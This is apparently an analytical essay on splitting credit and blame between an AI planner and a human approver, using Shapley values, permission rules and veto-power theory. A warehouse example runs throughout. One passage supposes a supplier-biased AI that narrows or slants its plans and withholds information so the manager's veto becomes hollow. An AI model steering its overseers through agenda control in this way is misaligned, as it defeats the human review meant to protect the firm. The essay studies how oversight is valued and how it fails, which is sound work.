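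The researchers also show how much the baseline matters in a small puzzle called DoorKey, where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The best run takes 13 steps. If the baseline is a random policy, all the steps get similar credit because a single mistake could ruin the run, though the last few get less. If the baseline is a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, since that policy would have taken them anyway. The credit goes instead to fetching the key, opening the door and moving around the first room.

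The method builds on *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), which draws the baseline from what normally happens so that unusual causes get more credit, as they do in everyday explanations. A forest fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people blame the spark because oxygen is always there.

This is sensible for explaining a surprise, but it undervalues reliable oversight. Suppose a manager picks the 90-point plan in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth nobody is available and the staff carry out the top-ranked plan, worth 60 points. The normal outcome is then worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 points. With the AI's list held fixed, the manager's choice gets 3 points of credit instead of 30. More dependable managers therefore get less credit, even though the warehouse would lose just as much without them.

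### Separating skill from luck

Li and colleagues also wanted to avoid giving agents credit for luck. In their test, an agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin flip determines it regardless of the last action. Either branch can end with a reward of 1, so the reward alone cannot show whether the last action mattered. The counterfactual method gives the last action credit on the skill branch and none on the luck branch. It also gives the first action more credit when that action led to the skill branch.

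The method does this by reusing the chance events recorded in the real run. The simulation keeps them as long as the replayed run is in the same situation and takes the same action as the real one, so they cancel out when the method subtracts one reward from the other. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip adds 100 or nothing to the reward and the agent's action adds 1 or nothing. We would learn almost nothing about the action by comparing two runs with separate coin flips, but when both runs use the same flip, the difference in reward is exactly 1.

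The same idea applies to the warehouse. Suppose a mild winter cuts heating costs by 20 points whatever anyone does, and total savings are 110. If the firm keeps its old estimates of 0 for neither party, 40 for the manager alone and 60 for the AI alone, the manager's share is ½ × 40 + ½(110 − 60) = 45 and the AI's is 65. Each share includes 10 points from the weather. If the firm instead adds the effect of the mild winter to all four values, they become 20, 60, 80 and 110. The shares return to 35 and 55, and neither party gets credit for the 20 points due to the weather.

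In training, the new method made a difference mainly when rewards were noisy. In the skill-and-luck test, several older methods matched or beat it when there was no noise, but it beat all of them when noise was moderate. The method needs a simulator that can restart from a recorded situation, which few workplaces have. It also assumes that chance events at different steps are independent, and it draws new events once the replay departs from the real run. A mild winter affects every month and every plan, so a simulation of the warehouse would need to treat the weather as part of the situation and keep it the same in each replay.

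### Credit for a plan nobody made

With the original baseline, a manager who always accepts the AI's top-ranked plan gets 20 points for an ability to plan alone that they did not use. A manager who does harm gets credit for it too. Suppose the manager rejects the top-ranked plan and picks one that saves only 50:

manager's share = ½ × 40 + ½(50 − 60) = 20 − 5 = 15

The warehouse would have saved 10 points more if the manager had stayed at home.

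Experiments have found people lowering an AI's performance in this way, and Amin and colleagues offer a theory of why. They show that the benefit of giving someone an AI's advice equals the value of the new information in it, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. In the warehouse, a perfect chooser could have used the list to go from 40 to 90, a gain of 50. The manager reached only 50, a gain of 10, so the penalty was 40. This manager still does better with the AI than without it, but the firm would do better to let the AI decide alone. One cause of the penalty they study is *correlation neglect*, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent confirmation of what they already believe, although both rest on the same evidence.

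The Shapley value splits every change in the joint value equally, so the manager bears only half of that penalty. The AI loses the other 20 points, even though it supplied exactly the same list.

We could remove the credit for unused ability by setting v(person) to zero. The table shows the manager's share with that change, and also with a second change, which assumes that the AI's plans do nothing without approval.

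| What the manager does | Joint value | v(person) = 40, v(AI) = 60 | v(person) = 0, v(AI) = 60 | v(person) = 0, v(AI) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the fourth-ranked plan | 90 | 35 | 15 | 45 |
| Accepts the top-ranked plan | 60 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Picks a worse plan | 50 | 15 | −5 | 25 |

With v(person) = 0 and v(AI) = 60, the manager who approves everything gets nothing and the one who does harm gets a negative share. Setting v(person) to 0 seems right if the manager's only job is to choose, because without a list there is nothing to choose from. It also keeps a person's credit for selecting separate from their talent for planning.

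But this number is wrong if the manager would have made a plan without the AI. The AI's share for the fourth-ranked plan rises from 55 to 75, as if the warehouse would have saved nothing without it. A firm that used this figure to value the AI would ignore the 40 points the manager could have achieved alone.

The better model depends on what the share is for. If the firm wants to record what it gained from having each party, v(person) should be what the manager would have achieved without the AI, and a manager who approves everything will get some credit for being a capable fallback. If the firm wants to judge the manager's choices, v(person) should be zero. The Shapley value then adds little, because the manager's share is half of v(both) − v(AI), and the firm might as well use the full differences of 30, 0 and −10.

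When the software waits for permission, setting v(person) to zero also does not show whether a manager is approving plans without judging them. In the last column, the manager who accepts everything gets 30 of the 60 points because the software needs approval to act. A firm that wants to know whether its managers exercise judgment should compare their choices with the AI's top-ranked plan, even if the software would never carry out that plan without them.

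## Does it matter that the AI goes first and the person can refuse?

Comparing the manager's choice with the AI's top-ranked plan treats the AI as going first and the manager second, which is how the warehouse works. The Shapley value gives half its weight to the opposite order, in which the manager joins before there are any plans to choose from. It also doesn't account for the manager's right to reject all ten plans, unless whoever sets up the game has allowed for it in v(AI). Game theorists have separate rules for the order of work and the right to refuse. In the warehouse, a rule based on the order of work lowers the manager's share from 35 to 30, and a rule based on the right to refuse raises it to 65.

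### Counting only the real order

Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, studied games in which some players can join only after others. They kept Shapley's method of averaging marginal contributions, but used only the orders that the constraints allow. If the manager can join only once the AI has produced a list, just one order remains and there is nothing to average. The result is the *fixed-order rule*:

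AI's share = v(AI) − v(nobody) = 60

person's share = v(both) − v(AI) = 90 − 60 = 30

The manager gets 30, the improvement over the unchecked AI, just as under the difference-made rule. But here the shares add up to 90, because the AI gets its solo value of 60 instead of the 50 it adds to the manager's own planning.

The fixed-order rule treats empty approval more sensibly than the Shapley value does, since a manager who accepts the top-ranked plan gets no credit and one who picks a worse plan bears the whole loss. The manager's solo value of 40 doesn't affect the split because the constraints exclude a manager working without the AI, so the firm doesn't have to estimate that value, which would be difficult.

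It also makes the rule a poor way to value the AI. The AI gets 60 whether the manager alone would have saved nothing or 85. The 60 comes entirely from the top-ranked plan, which nobody used, so the AI gets no credit for drafting the fourth-ranked plan that the staff carried out.

Going last can also be a large advantage. In the warehouse where neither party can achieve anything alone, the fixed-order rule gives the manager all 90 points and the AI none. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) notes that joining last helps a party in games where it adds more when others are already present. In the main example the two parties' ideas overlap, so the manager gets less by joining last (30) than by joining first (40).

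With more than two parties, someone who contributes nothing can shift credit between the others. Suppose savings of 90 require both the AI's plan and a surveyor's measurements, which can come in either order. Each gets 45. Now add a clerk who files the AI's plan once it exists, which adds nothing to the savings. The clerk must come after the AI, which leaves three possible orders. The AI comes after the surveyor, and so gets credit for completing the pair, in only one of them. Its share falls to 30 and the surveyor's rises to 60. Algaba and van den Brink describe a version of the rule that removes such players before counting the orders.

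### Giving the two orders different weights

The Shapley value and the fixed-order rule are both special cases of a more general formula. If w is the weight on the order in which the AI joins first, then

person's share = w[v(both) − v(AI)] + (1 − w)[v(person) − v(nobody)]

AI's share = w[v(AI) − v(nobody)] + (1 − w)[v(both) − v(person)]

In the warehouse these come to 40 − 10w for the manager and 50 + 10w for the AI. A weight of ½ gives the Shapley value and a weight of 1 gives the fixed-order rule. The weight matters little here because it affects only the 10 points that either party would have supplied without the other, such as the savings from clearing the blocked aisle, and these go to whoever joins first. If all 90 points required both parties, the manager's share would be 90w, so the weight would determine the entire split.

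Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use weights of this kind to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They keep Shapley's other three conditions but drop symmetry. They argue that when one input causes another and the two carry the same information, we may want to credit the cause alone instead of splitting the credit equally.

They tested this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of all the other inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. It helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses, and because it came early in the order, it got the credit for the information it shared with them. An AI that drafts first gets the credit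 for the blocked aisle in the same way.

Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse weighting, which favours immediate causes over root causes. In the warehouse this means w = 0, with 40 for the manager and 50 for the AI. This contradicts the order of work, but a firm needs the 50 figure when deciding whether its managers should use AI at all. So the AI drafting first does not determine the weight by itself. Users of *shapr* (2025), a package that calculates asymmetric Shapley values, must specify the causal order themselves.

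### When the AI needs approval

Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1991), in *Games with Permission Structures*, study organisations in which some players can veto what others do. Their method, the *permission rule*, first removes from each coalition anyone who lacks a required permission and values the coalition by what the remaining members can achieve. It then calculates the Shapley value from these new coalition values. In the warehouse, the AI needs the manager's permission, but the manager doesn't need anyone's.

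| Coalition | Who can act | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The manager | The manager | 40 | 40 |
| The AI | Nobody, because the manager is not there to approve | 60 | 0 |
| Both | Both | 90 | 90 |

AI's share = ½ × 0 + ½(90 − 40) = 25

person's share = ½ × 40 + ½(90 − 0) = 65

The right to refuse is therefore worth 30 points to the manager, half of the AI's original solo value. Gilles and colleagues show that the same rule applies in larger organisations, where each player shares the value of its own work equally with everyone whose permission it needs.

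Their opening example shows how much a veto can be worth. A seller values an object at $10, one buyer values it at $20 and another at $30. The Shapley value gives the seller $21.67, the lower buyer $1.67 and the higher buyer $6.67. If the lower buyer turns out to own the object, the seller needs that buyer's permission to sell. The valuations stay the same, but the lower buyer's share rises to $13.33, while the seller's falls to $13.33 and the higher buyer's to $3.33.

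Faigle and Kern's rule and the permission rule can start from the same diagram, with the manager above the AI, and still exclude opposite coalitions. Faigle and Kern exclude the manager working without the AI, because the AI has to go first. Under the permission rule, the AI can do nothing without the manager. Faigle and Kern call the results "fundamentally different solution concepts".

The permission rule measures authority more than judgment. As long as the manager's own plans do no harm, the AI can never get more credit than the manager, however good its plans are. This is because the difference between their Shapley shares equals the difference between their solo values, and the rule makes the AI's solo value zero. The rule also drops the null-player condition, so a manager who has no plans and accepts everything still gets 30 of the 60 points. Gilles and colleagues treat such managers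 as necessary to the organisation even though they produce nothing.

Extra signatures have a similar effect. Suppose the firm adds a safety officer who must also approve the plan and always does. Each of the three gets 20, so the two people's combined share rises from 30 to 40, though nothing about the warehouse has changed. If either signature is enough, the AI gets 40 and the two people get 10 each. An extra approver can therefore raise or lower people's credit, depending on whether the plan needs both signatures or only one, even if neither person reads it.

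It may be more reasonable to share blame than praise with those who gave permission, since someone who approves a harmful plan is usually expected to answer for it. *The Permission-Owen Value* extends the rule to liability for harm that groups cause through a series of wrongful actions.

### The power of a veto

The *Shapley–Shubik index*, a standard measure of voting power, gives the same split of 40, 10 and 10 points. A player's index is the probability that the player turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the players arrive in random order. If a plan needs both the AI to propose it and the manager to approve it, whoever arrives second completes the winning coalition, so each has an index of 1/2. When either of two people can approve, the AI's index is 2/3 and each person's is 1/6. The AI's is larger because nothing can pass without its proposal, which in effect gives it a veto.

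The index also gives another way to understand the permission rule, by considering who could reach each possible level of savings. The manager can reach any level up to 40 alone and gets all of those points. Levels between 40 and 90 require both parties, so the manager and the AI split those 50 points equally, which gives the manager 65 in total and the AI 25. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on agreements between countries, proves a general result of this kind, in which a country's Shapley value is its power to complete a winning coalition, averaged over all targets.

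But the index doesn't depend on who proposes and who approves. It gives the AI and the manager ½ each, and would still do so if the manager wrote the plans and the AI approved them. *Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) discusses this criticism, which the political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis had made of power indices in general. They argued that setting the agenda has nothing to do with the probabilities in these indices.

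### The power to decide what is on offer

Setting the agenda can matter more than approving it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to a vote. The voters can only accept it or keep the status quo. The official therefore asks for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the status quo, and the worse the status quo is, the more the official can ask for.

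In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, voters decide on a plan to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more they will agree to spend on a new one. If it is bad enough, a majority approves a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. Romer and Rosenthal also found that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval. When every tax needs approval, a refusal leaves no money, and the official can use that threat to pass a very large budget.

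The warehouse could have the same problem. Suppose the AI's supplier also sells shelving and has built the AI to favour plans that use a lot of it. The AI offers a single plan, which saves 41 and fills the building with shelves. The manager, who could save only 40 alone, accepts it. The permission rule gives the manager 40.5 of the 41 points and the AI half a point, even though the supplier got all the shelving it wanted. The rule divides the savings correctly, but it doesn't account for the shelving because the shelving isn't part of the savings.

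A list of ten plans protects the manager better than a single offer, but only if the plans really differ. If all ten are full of shelving, the manager can choose little more than where the shelving goes.

An AI that explains its plans may have a further advantage. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models a proposer who chooses how much information to give the person with the veto. When both are sure to want a change in the same direction, the proposer does best by giving none. This supports Drexler's requirement that plans be legible, and suggests that the AI that wrote a plan shouldn't be the only source of information about it.

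Giving the veto to a committee would not necessarily help. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, much of the earlier theory held that voters could greatly reduce an agenda setter's power by voting strategically. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a setter who can make one proposal after another, each fitted to the result of the previous votes. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial status quo, even though the voters think ahead. A single manager is safer against such a setter, because one person can always keep the status quo by refusing every proposal.

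### How far the outcome moves

Napel and Widgrén propose a measure of power that can include agenda-setting. They define a player's power as how far the outcome would move if that player's preferences or actions changed. They calculate it by comparing the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", which is what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. The fixed-order rule's 30 comes from this kind of comparison, with the top-ranked plan as the shadow outcome.

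The measure is meant partly to separate power from luck. Under the Treaty of Rome, Luxembourg never had enough votes to decide a result in the European Economic Community, but it did well because Belgium and the Netherlands had similar views. A manager who likes everything the AI proposes may likewise have no power over the result and do well only because the proposals happen to match the manager's preferences.

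Suppose the plans differ only in how much of the floor goes to shelving. It is 20% now, and the manager would like 40%. The manager dislikes too much shelving as much as too little, so will accept any plan from 20% to 60%, since both limits are equally far from 40%. The supplier has given the AI its own target. The last two columns show how many percentage points the result moves if we raise the manager's ideal, or the AI's target, by one point.

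| What the manager can choose | AI's target | Result | Effect of manager's ideal | Effect of AI's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan or no change | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| One plan or no change | 100% | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| Any amount of shelving | 100% | 40% | 1 | 0 |

When the AI's target is 50%, the manager's veto makes no difference. The AI offers its target and the manager accepts, even though it isn't what the manager wanted. When the target is 100%, the veto keeps the AI from reaching its target, but the manager ends up no better off than with no change. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each party ½ in both cases, because every change needs a proposal and an approval.

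The manager is clearly better off with the free choice in the last row, although the 1 there looks like less power than the 2 in the middle row. Napel and Widgrén also ask whether the change in the outcome would match the change in what the player wants. It does only with the free choice, because the result then follows the manager's wishes exactly.

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler object that power is a general ability, which should not depend on what anyone happens to want. Napel and Widgrén responded in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. The objection has some force here, because the manager has the same right to refuse whether the AI's target is 50% or 100%. Napel and Widgrén's approach can partly answer it by averaging over the preferences players might have. If the two targets are equally likely, the manager's average effect under a single offer is 1 and the AI's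 is ½. These averages do not divide the 90 points, so they can supplement a rule for credit but not replace one.

### Which rule fits which deployment

How to divide the savings depends mainly on whether the AI could really act without approval and whether we count one order or both.

| | AI can act without approval | AI needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders count equally | AI 55, manager 35 (Shapley value) | AI 25, manager 65 (permission rule) |
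| Only the AI-first order counts | AI 60, manager 30 (fixed-order rule) | AI 0, manager 90 |

The last cell shows why a firm should not combine the two ideas. An AI that needs approval achieves nothing by joining first, so the manager gets credit for all 90 points, including 50 that the manager could not have saved alone.

If the AI acts unless someone stops it, the fixed-order rule best credits the manager's choice, because the 60 is then what would have happened if the manager had done nothing. If the AI needs approval, the permission rule better records how much depended on each party. When the manager and the AI pass drafts back and forth and either might start, neither order is the real one, so it is reasonable to weight the two orders equally, as the Shapley value does. The same reasoning applies when the manager's refusal prevents a disaster.

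The firm has to check what the software can do to find out whether approval is really necessary. A rule in the staff handbook does not stop an AI whose account can place orders and send instructions to staff. Some approval systems also treat silence as consent. If a plan goes ahead after 48 hours unless someone objects, the AI can act without approval, and v(AI) is still 60.

Some cases fall in between. If one unapproved plan in ten gets through by mistake, v(AI) is 6 on average, and the shares are 28 for the AI and 62 for the manager. As that fraction rises, the shares move steadily towards the Shapley value's 55 and 35.

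The firm should also check what happens after a refusal. The manager's 65 points depend on the manager still being able to save 40 after turning down the AI. If the firm has cut its planning staff and a refusal means doing nothing, v(person) is 0 and the permission rule gives each party 45. The manager still has the same approval button, but the warehouse now loses everything the AI's plan would have saved if the manager refuses. This puts the manager in the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's voters with a very bad bridge.

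## How much credit does a person earn for vetoing a disaster?

So far, the worst an unchecked AI could do in the warehouse was produce a smaller saving. Suppose now that in 2% of cases the AI's top-ranked plan puts heavy racking on a part of the floor that cannot bear the weight, and that carrying out the plan would cost 10,000 points, or ten million dollars. The manager knows the floor, always notices the problem and picks the fourth-ranked plan as usual. The joint value therefore stays at 90, and the manager alone would still save 40.

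Only the AI's solo value changes. If the staff carry out the top-ranked plan unless someone stops them, its expected value is

v(AI) = 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × (−10,000) = −141.2

and the Shapley shares are

person's share = ½ × 40 + ½(90 + 141.2) = 135.6

AI's share = ½ × (−141.2) + ½(90 − 40) = −45.6

The manager gets more credit than the whole outcome is worth, and the AI's negative share offsets the excess. The AI's share is negative because the formula also counts the order in which the AI joins first, with nobody to check it. The AI still raises this manager's savings from 40 to 90, so its negative share isn't a reason for the firm to get rid of it.

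### Before and after the fact

The 135.6 is *before-the-fact credit*, which we calculate from expected values. *After-the-fact credit* comes from what happened in one particular case. On an ordinary day the shares are still 35 and 55. On a day when the manager stops a dangerous plan, v(AI) is −10,000:

person's share = ½ × 40 + ½(90 + 10,000) = 5,065

AI's share = ½ × (−10,000) + ½(90 − 40) = −4,975

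Additivity, one of Shapley's four conditions, makes the before-the-fact split the average of the after-the-fact splits. Suppose that 98 of a hundred jobs are ordinary and two are dangerous. If the jobs are treated as one large game, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the hundred small games. The manager gets 98 × 35 + 2 × 5,065 = 13,560, and the AI gets 98 × 55 − 2 × 4,975 = −4,560. Dividing by a hundred gives the before-the-fact split, which is 135.6 for the manager and −45.6 for the AI.

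This average is a good summary only for a firm that considers a 2% chance of losing 10,000 exactly as bad as losing 200 for certain. Roth (1977) proved in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* that the Shapley value measures what a game is worth to a player only if the player is neutral both to ordinary risk of this kind and to "strategic risk", the uncertainty about how one will fare with the other players. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing ten million dollars should enter a figure larger than 10,000 for that loss.

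The choice of formula also matters more if we keep the coalition values random instead of averaging them first. *On three Shapley-like solutions for cooperative games with random payoffs* shows by example that three formulas that all give the Shapley value when payoffs are fixed can give three different answers when payoffs are random.

Game theorists have mostly studied uncertainty about the value that players produce together. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, describe a model by Suijs and colleagues in which the players agree in advance how to divide the expected value of their joint work, and what fraction each will take of any difference between the actual and expected value. In the warehouse there is never such a difference, because the pair saves 90 whatever the AI ranks first, so the manager would get the same amount on the day of a catch as on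 any other day. The only uncertainty is about what the AI would have done unchecked, a situation that never occurs.

After-the-fact credit depends heavily on luck. Suppose equally careful managers handle fifty jobs each. About 36% will never meet a dangerous plan, and each of those managers will earn a total credit of 1,750. A manager who meets exactly one will earn 6,780. Before-the-fact credit is therefore the better measure of what the manager's role is worth, while after-the-fact credit belongs in an account of a particular incident.

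In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for software. Forward responsibility covers everything a system might do, and backward responsibility explains one recorded failure. To calculate backward responsibility, they keep the recorded run fixed except at a chosen set of points and check whether different behaviour at those points could have avoided the failure. They then turn the answers into Shapley values. The method needs a failure, so it doesn't apply when the manager stops the plan.

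### Bits and points

Stopping an occasional bad plan may seem a small achievement next to finding the best plan out of ten. Measured in bits, it is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes measuring how strongly a process steers the world by how small a target it hits. If f is the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then

optimization power in bits = log₂(1/f)

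Picking the best of ten plans narrows the options to one tenth, which is 3.3 bits. Avoiding the worst 2% of outcomes still leaves 98% of them, which is only about 0.03 bits.

The order reverses if we count points. A plan drawn at random from the original list saves 30 points on average, so picking the best one is worth 60 points more. Removing a 2% chance of losing 10,000 points is worth 200 points. The manager gains about 18 points per bit by choosing the best plan and nearly 7,000 per bit by avoiding the disaster.

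The two measures differ because bits depend only on how the outcomes rank. The veto would be worth 0.03 bits whether the loss were ten points or ten million. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly takes one bit, the same as setting a lamp switch. He adds that if we know each outcome's value, we can measure how improbably high a plan's expected value is. But this still measures how rare such a plan is, and two equally rare plans can differ enormously in what they save.

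*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar criticism of *empowerment*, which measures in bits how much a person's actions can affect future states. Because empowerment is not tied to any reward, a loss of empowerment does not show what the person can still achieve by their own standards. A manager choosing among ten plans with ten different results has at most 3.3 bits of empowerment, whether or not one of the plans would make the floor collapse.

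Bits have an advantage when nobody can put a value on the outcomes, because they require only a ranking. They also roughly measure how much of the search each party did. If the AI's list contains the best ten of a million possible layouts, the AI has contributed 16.6 bits and the manager's choice adds 3.3. But a firm that used bits to decide how carefully to check for disasters would check far too little.

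### The disaster caught and the disaster missed

Now suppose the manager overlooks the problem and lets the dangerous plan through. The joint value is then −10,000, the same as if the AI had acted alone. The table gives the after-the-fact credit for this case and for the case where the manager catches the problem, with the manager's share first and the AI's second.

| Rule | Caught: manager / AI | Missed: manager / AI |
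|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5,065 / −4,975 | 20 / −10,020 |
| Fixed-order rule | 10,090 / −10,000 | 0 / −10,000 |
| Permission rule | 65 / 25 | −4,980 / −5,020 |
| Difference-made rule | 10,090 / 50 | 0 / −10,040 |

The strangest entry is the 20 points that the Shapley value gives a manager who let the disaster happen. A manager who approves a harmless top-ranked plan gets the same 20 points, which are half of the 40 that the manager would have saved alone. In the disaster case, the manager is credited for what would have happened without the AI, when the floor would never have been in danger.

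We can remove this credit by counting only the harm. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for groups of AI agents. It measures how much each set of actions raises the risk above a safe baseline, then uses the Shapley value to divide the increase among the actions. An action that does not affect the risk in any combination gets zero. With this method, the AI gets −10,000 for the missed disaster and the manager gets zero. Zero is more sensible than 20, but it still treats a manager who approved a disaster the same as one who was on holiday.

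Under the permission rule, an absent manager approves nothing, so there is no disaster and v(AI) is zero. When the manager catches a dangerous plan, the manager therefore earns 65 and the AI earns 25, the same as on an ordinary day. If the manager approves the plan, they share the loss almost equally, because the disaster needed both of them.

Under both the permission rule and the Shapley value, the manager's share is 5,045 higher for catching the plan than for missing it, because both give the manager half of the 10,090 difference in the joint value. But the Shapley value treats the veto as a large achievement and the miss as roughly neutral, while the permission rule treats the veto as routine and the miss as a large failure. As with ordinary savings, a firm should choose between them by checking what its software does without approval. If the software would go ahead with the plan, the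 Shapley value fits, because the manager has prevented a loss, like a night watchman who finds a fire. If the software would wait, the permission rule fits, because the manager has only avoided causing a loss, like a pharmacist who declines to hand over the wrong drug.

The difference-made credits for a catch add up to 10,140, although the firm saved only 90. They are still useful for decisions. The firm would have lost 10,090 (the manager's credit) by sending the manager home that day, and 50 (the AI's credit) by switching off the AI and letting the manager plan alone.

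### Blame for letting it through

If the software acts by default, none of the rules in the table assigns the manager any blame for failing to stop a bad plan. The rules compare the manager with an absent one, who would not have stopped it either, but people usually assign blame by comparing the manager with one who did the job properly.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, build this comparison into the coalition values. The value of a coalition is the probability of the bad outcome when its members do what they actually did and everyone else does whatever would make that outcome least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If it had braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. The four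 probabilities of a crash are:

| Who behaves as they actually did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither car (both brake) | 0.12 |
| The first car only (the second brakes) | 0.6 |
| The second car only (the first brakes) | 0.2 |
| Both cars (neither brakes) | 1 |

The Shapley value then gives the first car 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24, because the first had more power to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, since there would have been that much risk even if both had braked.

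In the warehouse, the AI could have ranked a safe plan first, and the manager could have noticed the problem with the floor. Either would have reduced the probability of a collapse to zero, so each bears half the responsibility, or 5,000 points of the loss. This split is close to the permission rule's answer, but it holds even if the software acts by default. The method also accounts for how hard the problem was to see. If a careful manager would have noticed it only 30% of the time, the manager's share falls to ½ × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 and the AI's rises to 0.85. This method seems a better basis for blame than the figures in the earlier table, provided the firm can estimate what a careful manager would have noticed.

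Some disasters have several causes, any one of which would have been enough. *Shapley values* describes ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, when the first release does all the harm. If the harm is worth −10 million, the difference-made rule gives each person zero, because the other nine would have caused it anyway, and the Shapley value gives each −1 million. The warehouse case is similar if the manager, planning alone, would also have put the racking on the weak floor. All three coalition values are then −10,000, so the difference-made rule gives the manager and the AI zero each, and the Shapley value gives each −5,000.

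There is some disagreement over whether an average can show responsibility for a single incident. *FunnelAudit* (2026) gives a method for finding which controls in a recommender system were responsible for a particular result. For each control, the method looks for the smallest set of other changes that would leave the actual result as it was but make that control decisive. The paper objects to the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices because they also count situations where the result was already different from the actual one. The manager's 20 points come from such a situation, the one without an AI or a disaster.

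Baier and colleagues defend the average. They point out that a score based on the smallest set gives more responsibility to a part that is decisive in a single small combination than to one that is decisive in hundreds of slightly larger ones. In practice the two approaches often identify the same part as responsible. When *FunnelAudit* examined why a system had included an item, the control with the highest Shapley–Shubik score was a responsible one in at least 96% of incidents. So the average is a reasonable way to find candidates, but someone still has to check whether the top candidate's action mattered in the incident itself.

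### Credit that grows with the danger

Suppose the supplier releases a worse version of the AI, whose top-ranked plan is dangerous in 4% of cases instead of 2%. The manager still catches every one. The AI's solo value falls to 0.96 × 60 − 0.04 × 10,000 = −342.4, and the manager's Shapley share becomes

½ × 40 + ½(90 + 342.4) = 236.2

This is 100.6 more than before. The firm still saves 90, so no one is better off. The AI's share has fallen by the same 100.6, to −146.2.

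The increase correctly reflects how much depends on the manager, since the firm would now lose twice as much to disasters if the manager left. But it doesn't show that human oversight is getting better, because the manager is no more skilled and the software is more dangerous. A firm that reports the value of its oversight should report the software's danger separately.

People arguing about the Shapley value on an internet forum came up with a sillier version of the problem. A bus driver drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and takes the passengers to their destination early. The Shapley value gives the driver half the credit, because without the driver there would have been no bus to catch, and without Superman nobody would have arrived.

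This result depends on leaving the crash out of the accounts. Suppose that arriving early is worth 10 and a crash costs 1,000. The driver alone is then worth −1,000, Superman alone is worth 0 because there is nobody to rescue, and the two together are worth 10:

Superman's share = ½ × 0 + ½(10 + 1,000) = 505

driver's share = ½ × (−1,000) + ½(10 − 0) = −495

The driver now gets blame, as the AI does in the warehouse. Half the credit was the right answer to the wrong four numbers.

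Forum commenters also considered a driver whose fall distracts Superman from saving a different bus. That driver deserves no credit, or less than none. Similarly, if checking for weak floors takes the warehouse manager away from other work, the joint value is below 90, and the accounts should include the work left undone.

Another suggestion was to leave out parties who aren't pursuing the same goal, so that Superman gets all the credit if the driver didn't care about the passengers. If we leave out the AI and take its list as given, the manager is the only player and gets the full 10,090 for a catch, as under the fixed-order rule. This reasonably describes the manager's decision at the time, but it omits the AI's −10,000.

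The total is very different when the threat comes from outside. Suppose heavy snow is about to bring down the warehouse roof, which would also mean a loss of 10,000 points. The AI works out which section will fail first, the manager knows how to reach it, and neither could save the roof alone. Compared with doing nothing, each alone is worth 0 and the two together are worth 10,000, so the Shapley value gives each 5,000.

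| | Manager | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two save the roof from the snow | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| The manager stops the AI's dangerous plan | 5,065 | −4,975 | 90 |

The manager's credit is almost the same in both rows. In the first, the firm is 10,000 better off for having the pair. In the second, one of the pair created the danger, so the blame for creating it cancels the credit for averting it, and only the ordinary savings remain. If a firm published only its managers' credit, repeated dangerous plans from its software could look like a series of successful rescues.

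### Guessing the probability and the loss

For any probability of disaster p and loss L, the manager's before-the-fact share is

35 + ½p(L + 60)

provided the manager always catches the dangerous plan. Here are the results for some figures that a firm might consider plausible:

| Chance of disaster | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 36.1 | 45.1 | 135.1 |
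| 2% | 45.6 | 135.6 | 1,035.6 |
| 4% | 56.2 | 236.2 | 2,036.2 |

The manager does the same thing in every cell. The AI gets 90 minus the manager's share, so with a loss of 10,000, the AI's share is positive if the chance of disaster is below about 1.1% and negative if it is higher. Few firms could tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance by experience. If the true rate is 2%, a manager who reads 150 lists still has about a 5% chance of finding no dangerous plans.

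The size of the loss is even harder to check, because a successful veto prevents anyone from finding out. The racking might have brought down the floor, or it might have sagged on the first morning and wasted an afternoon's work. Other people might also have noticed the danger. If the forklift drivers would have spotted and fixed half of the dangerous plans, the chance of disaster without a manager is 1%, and the AI's share rises from −45.6 to 4.7.

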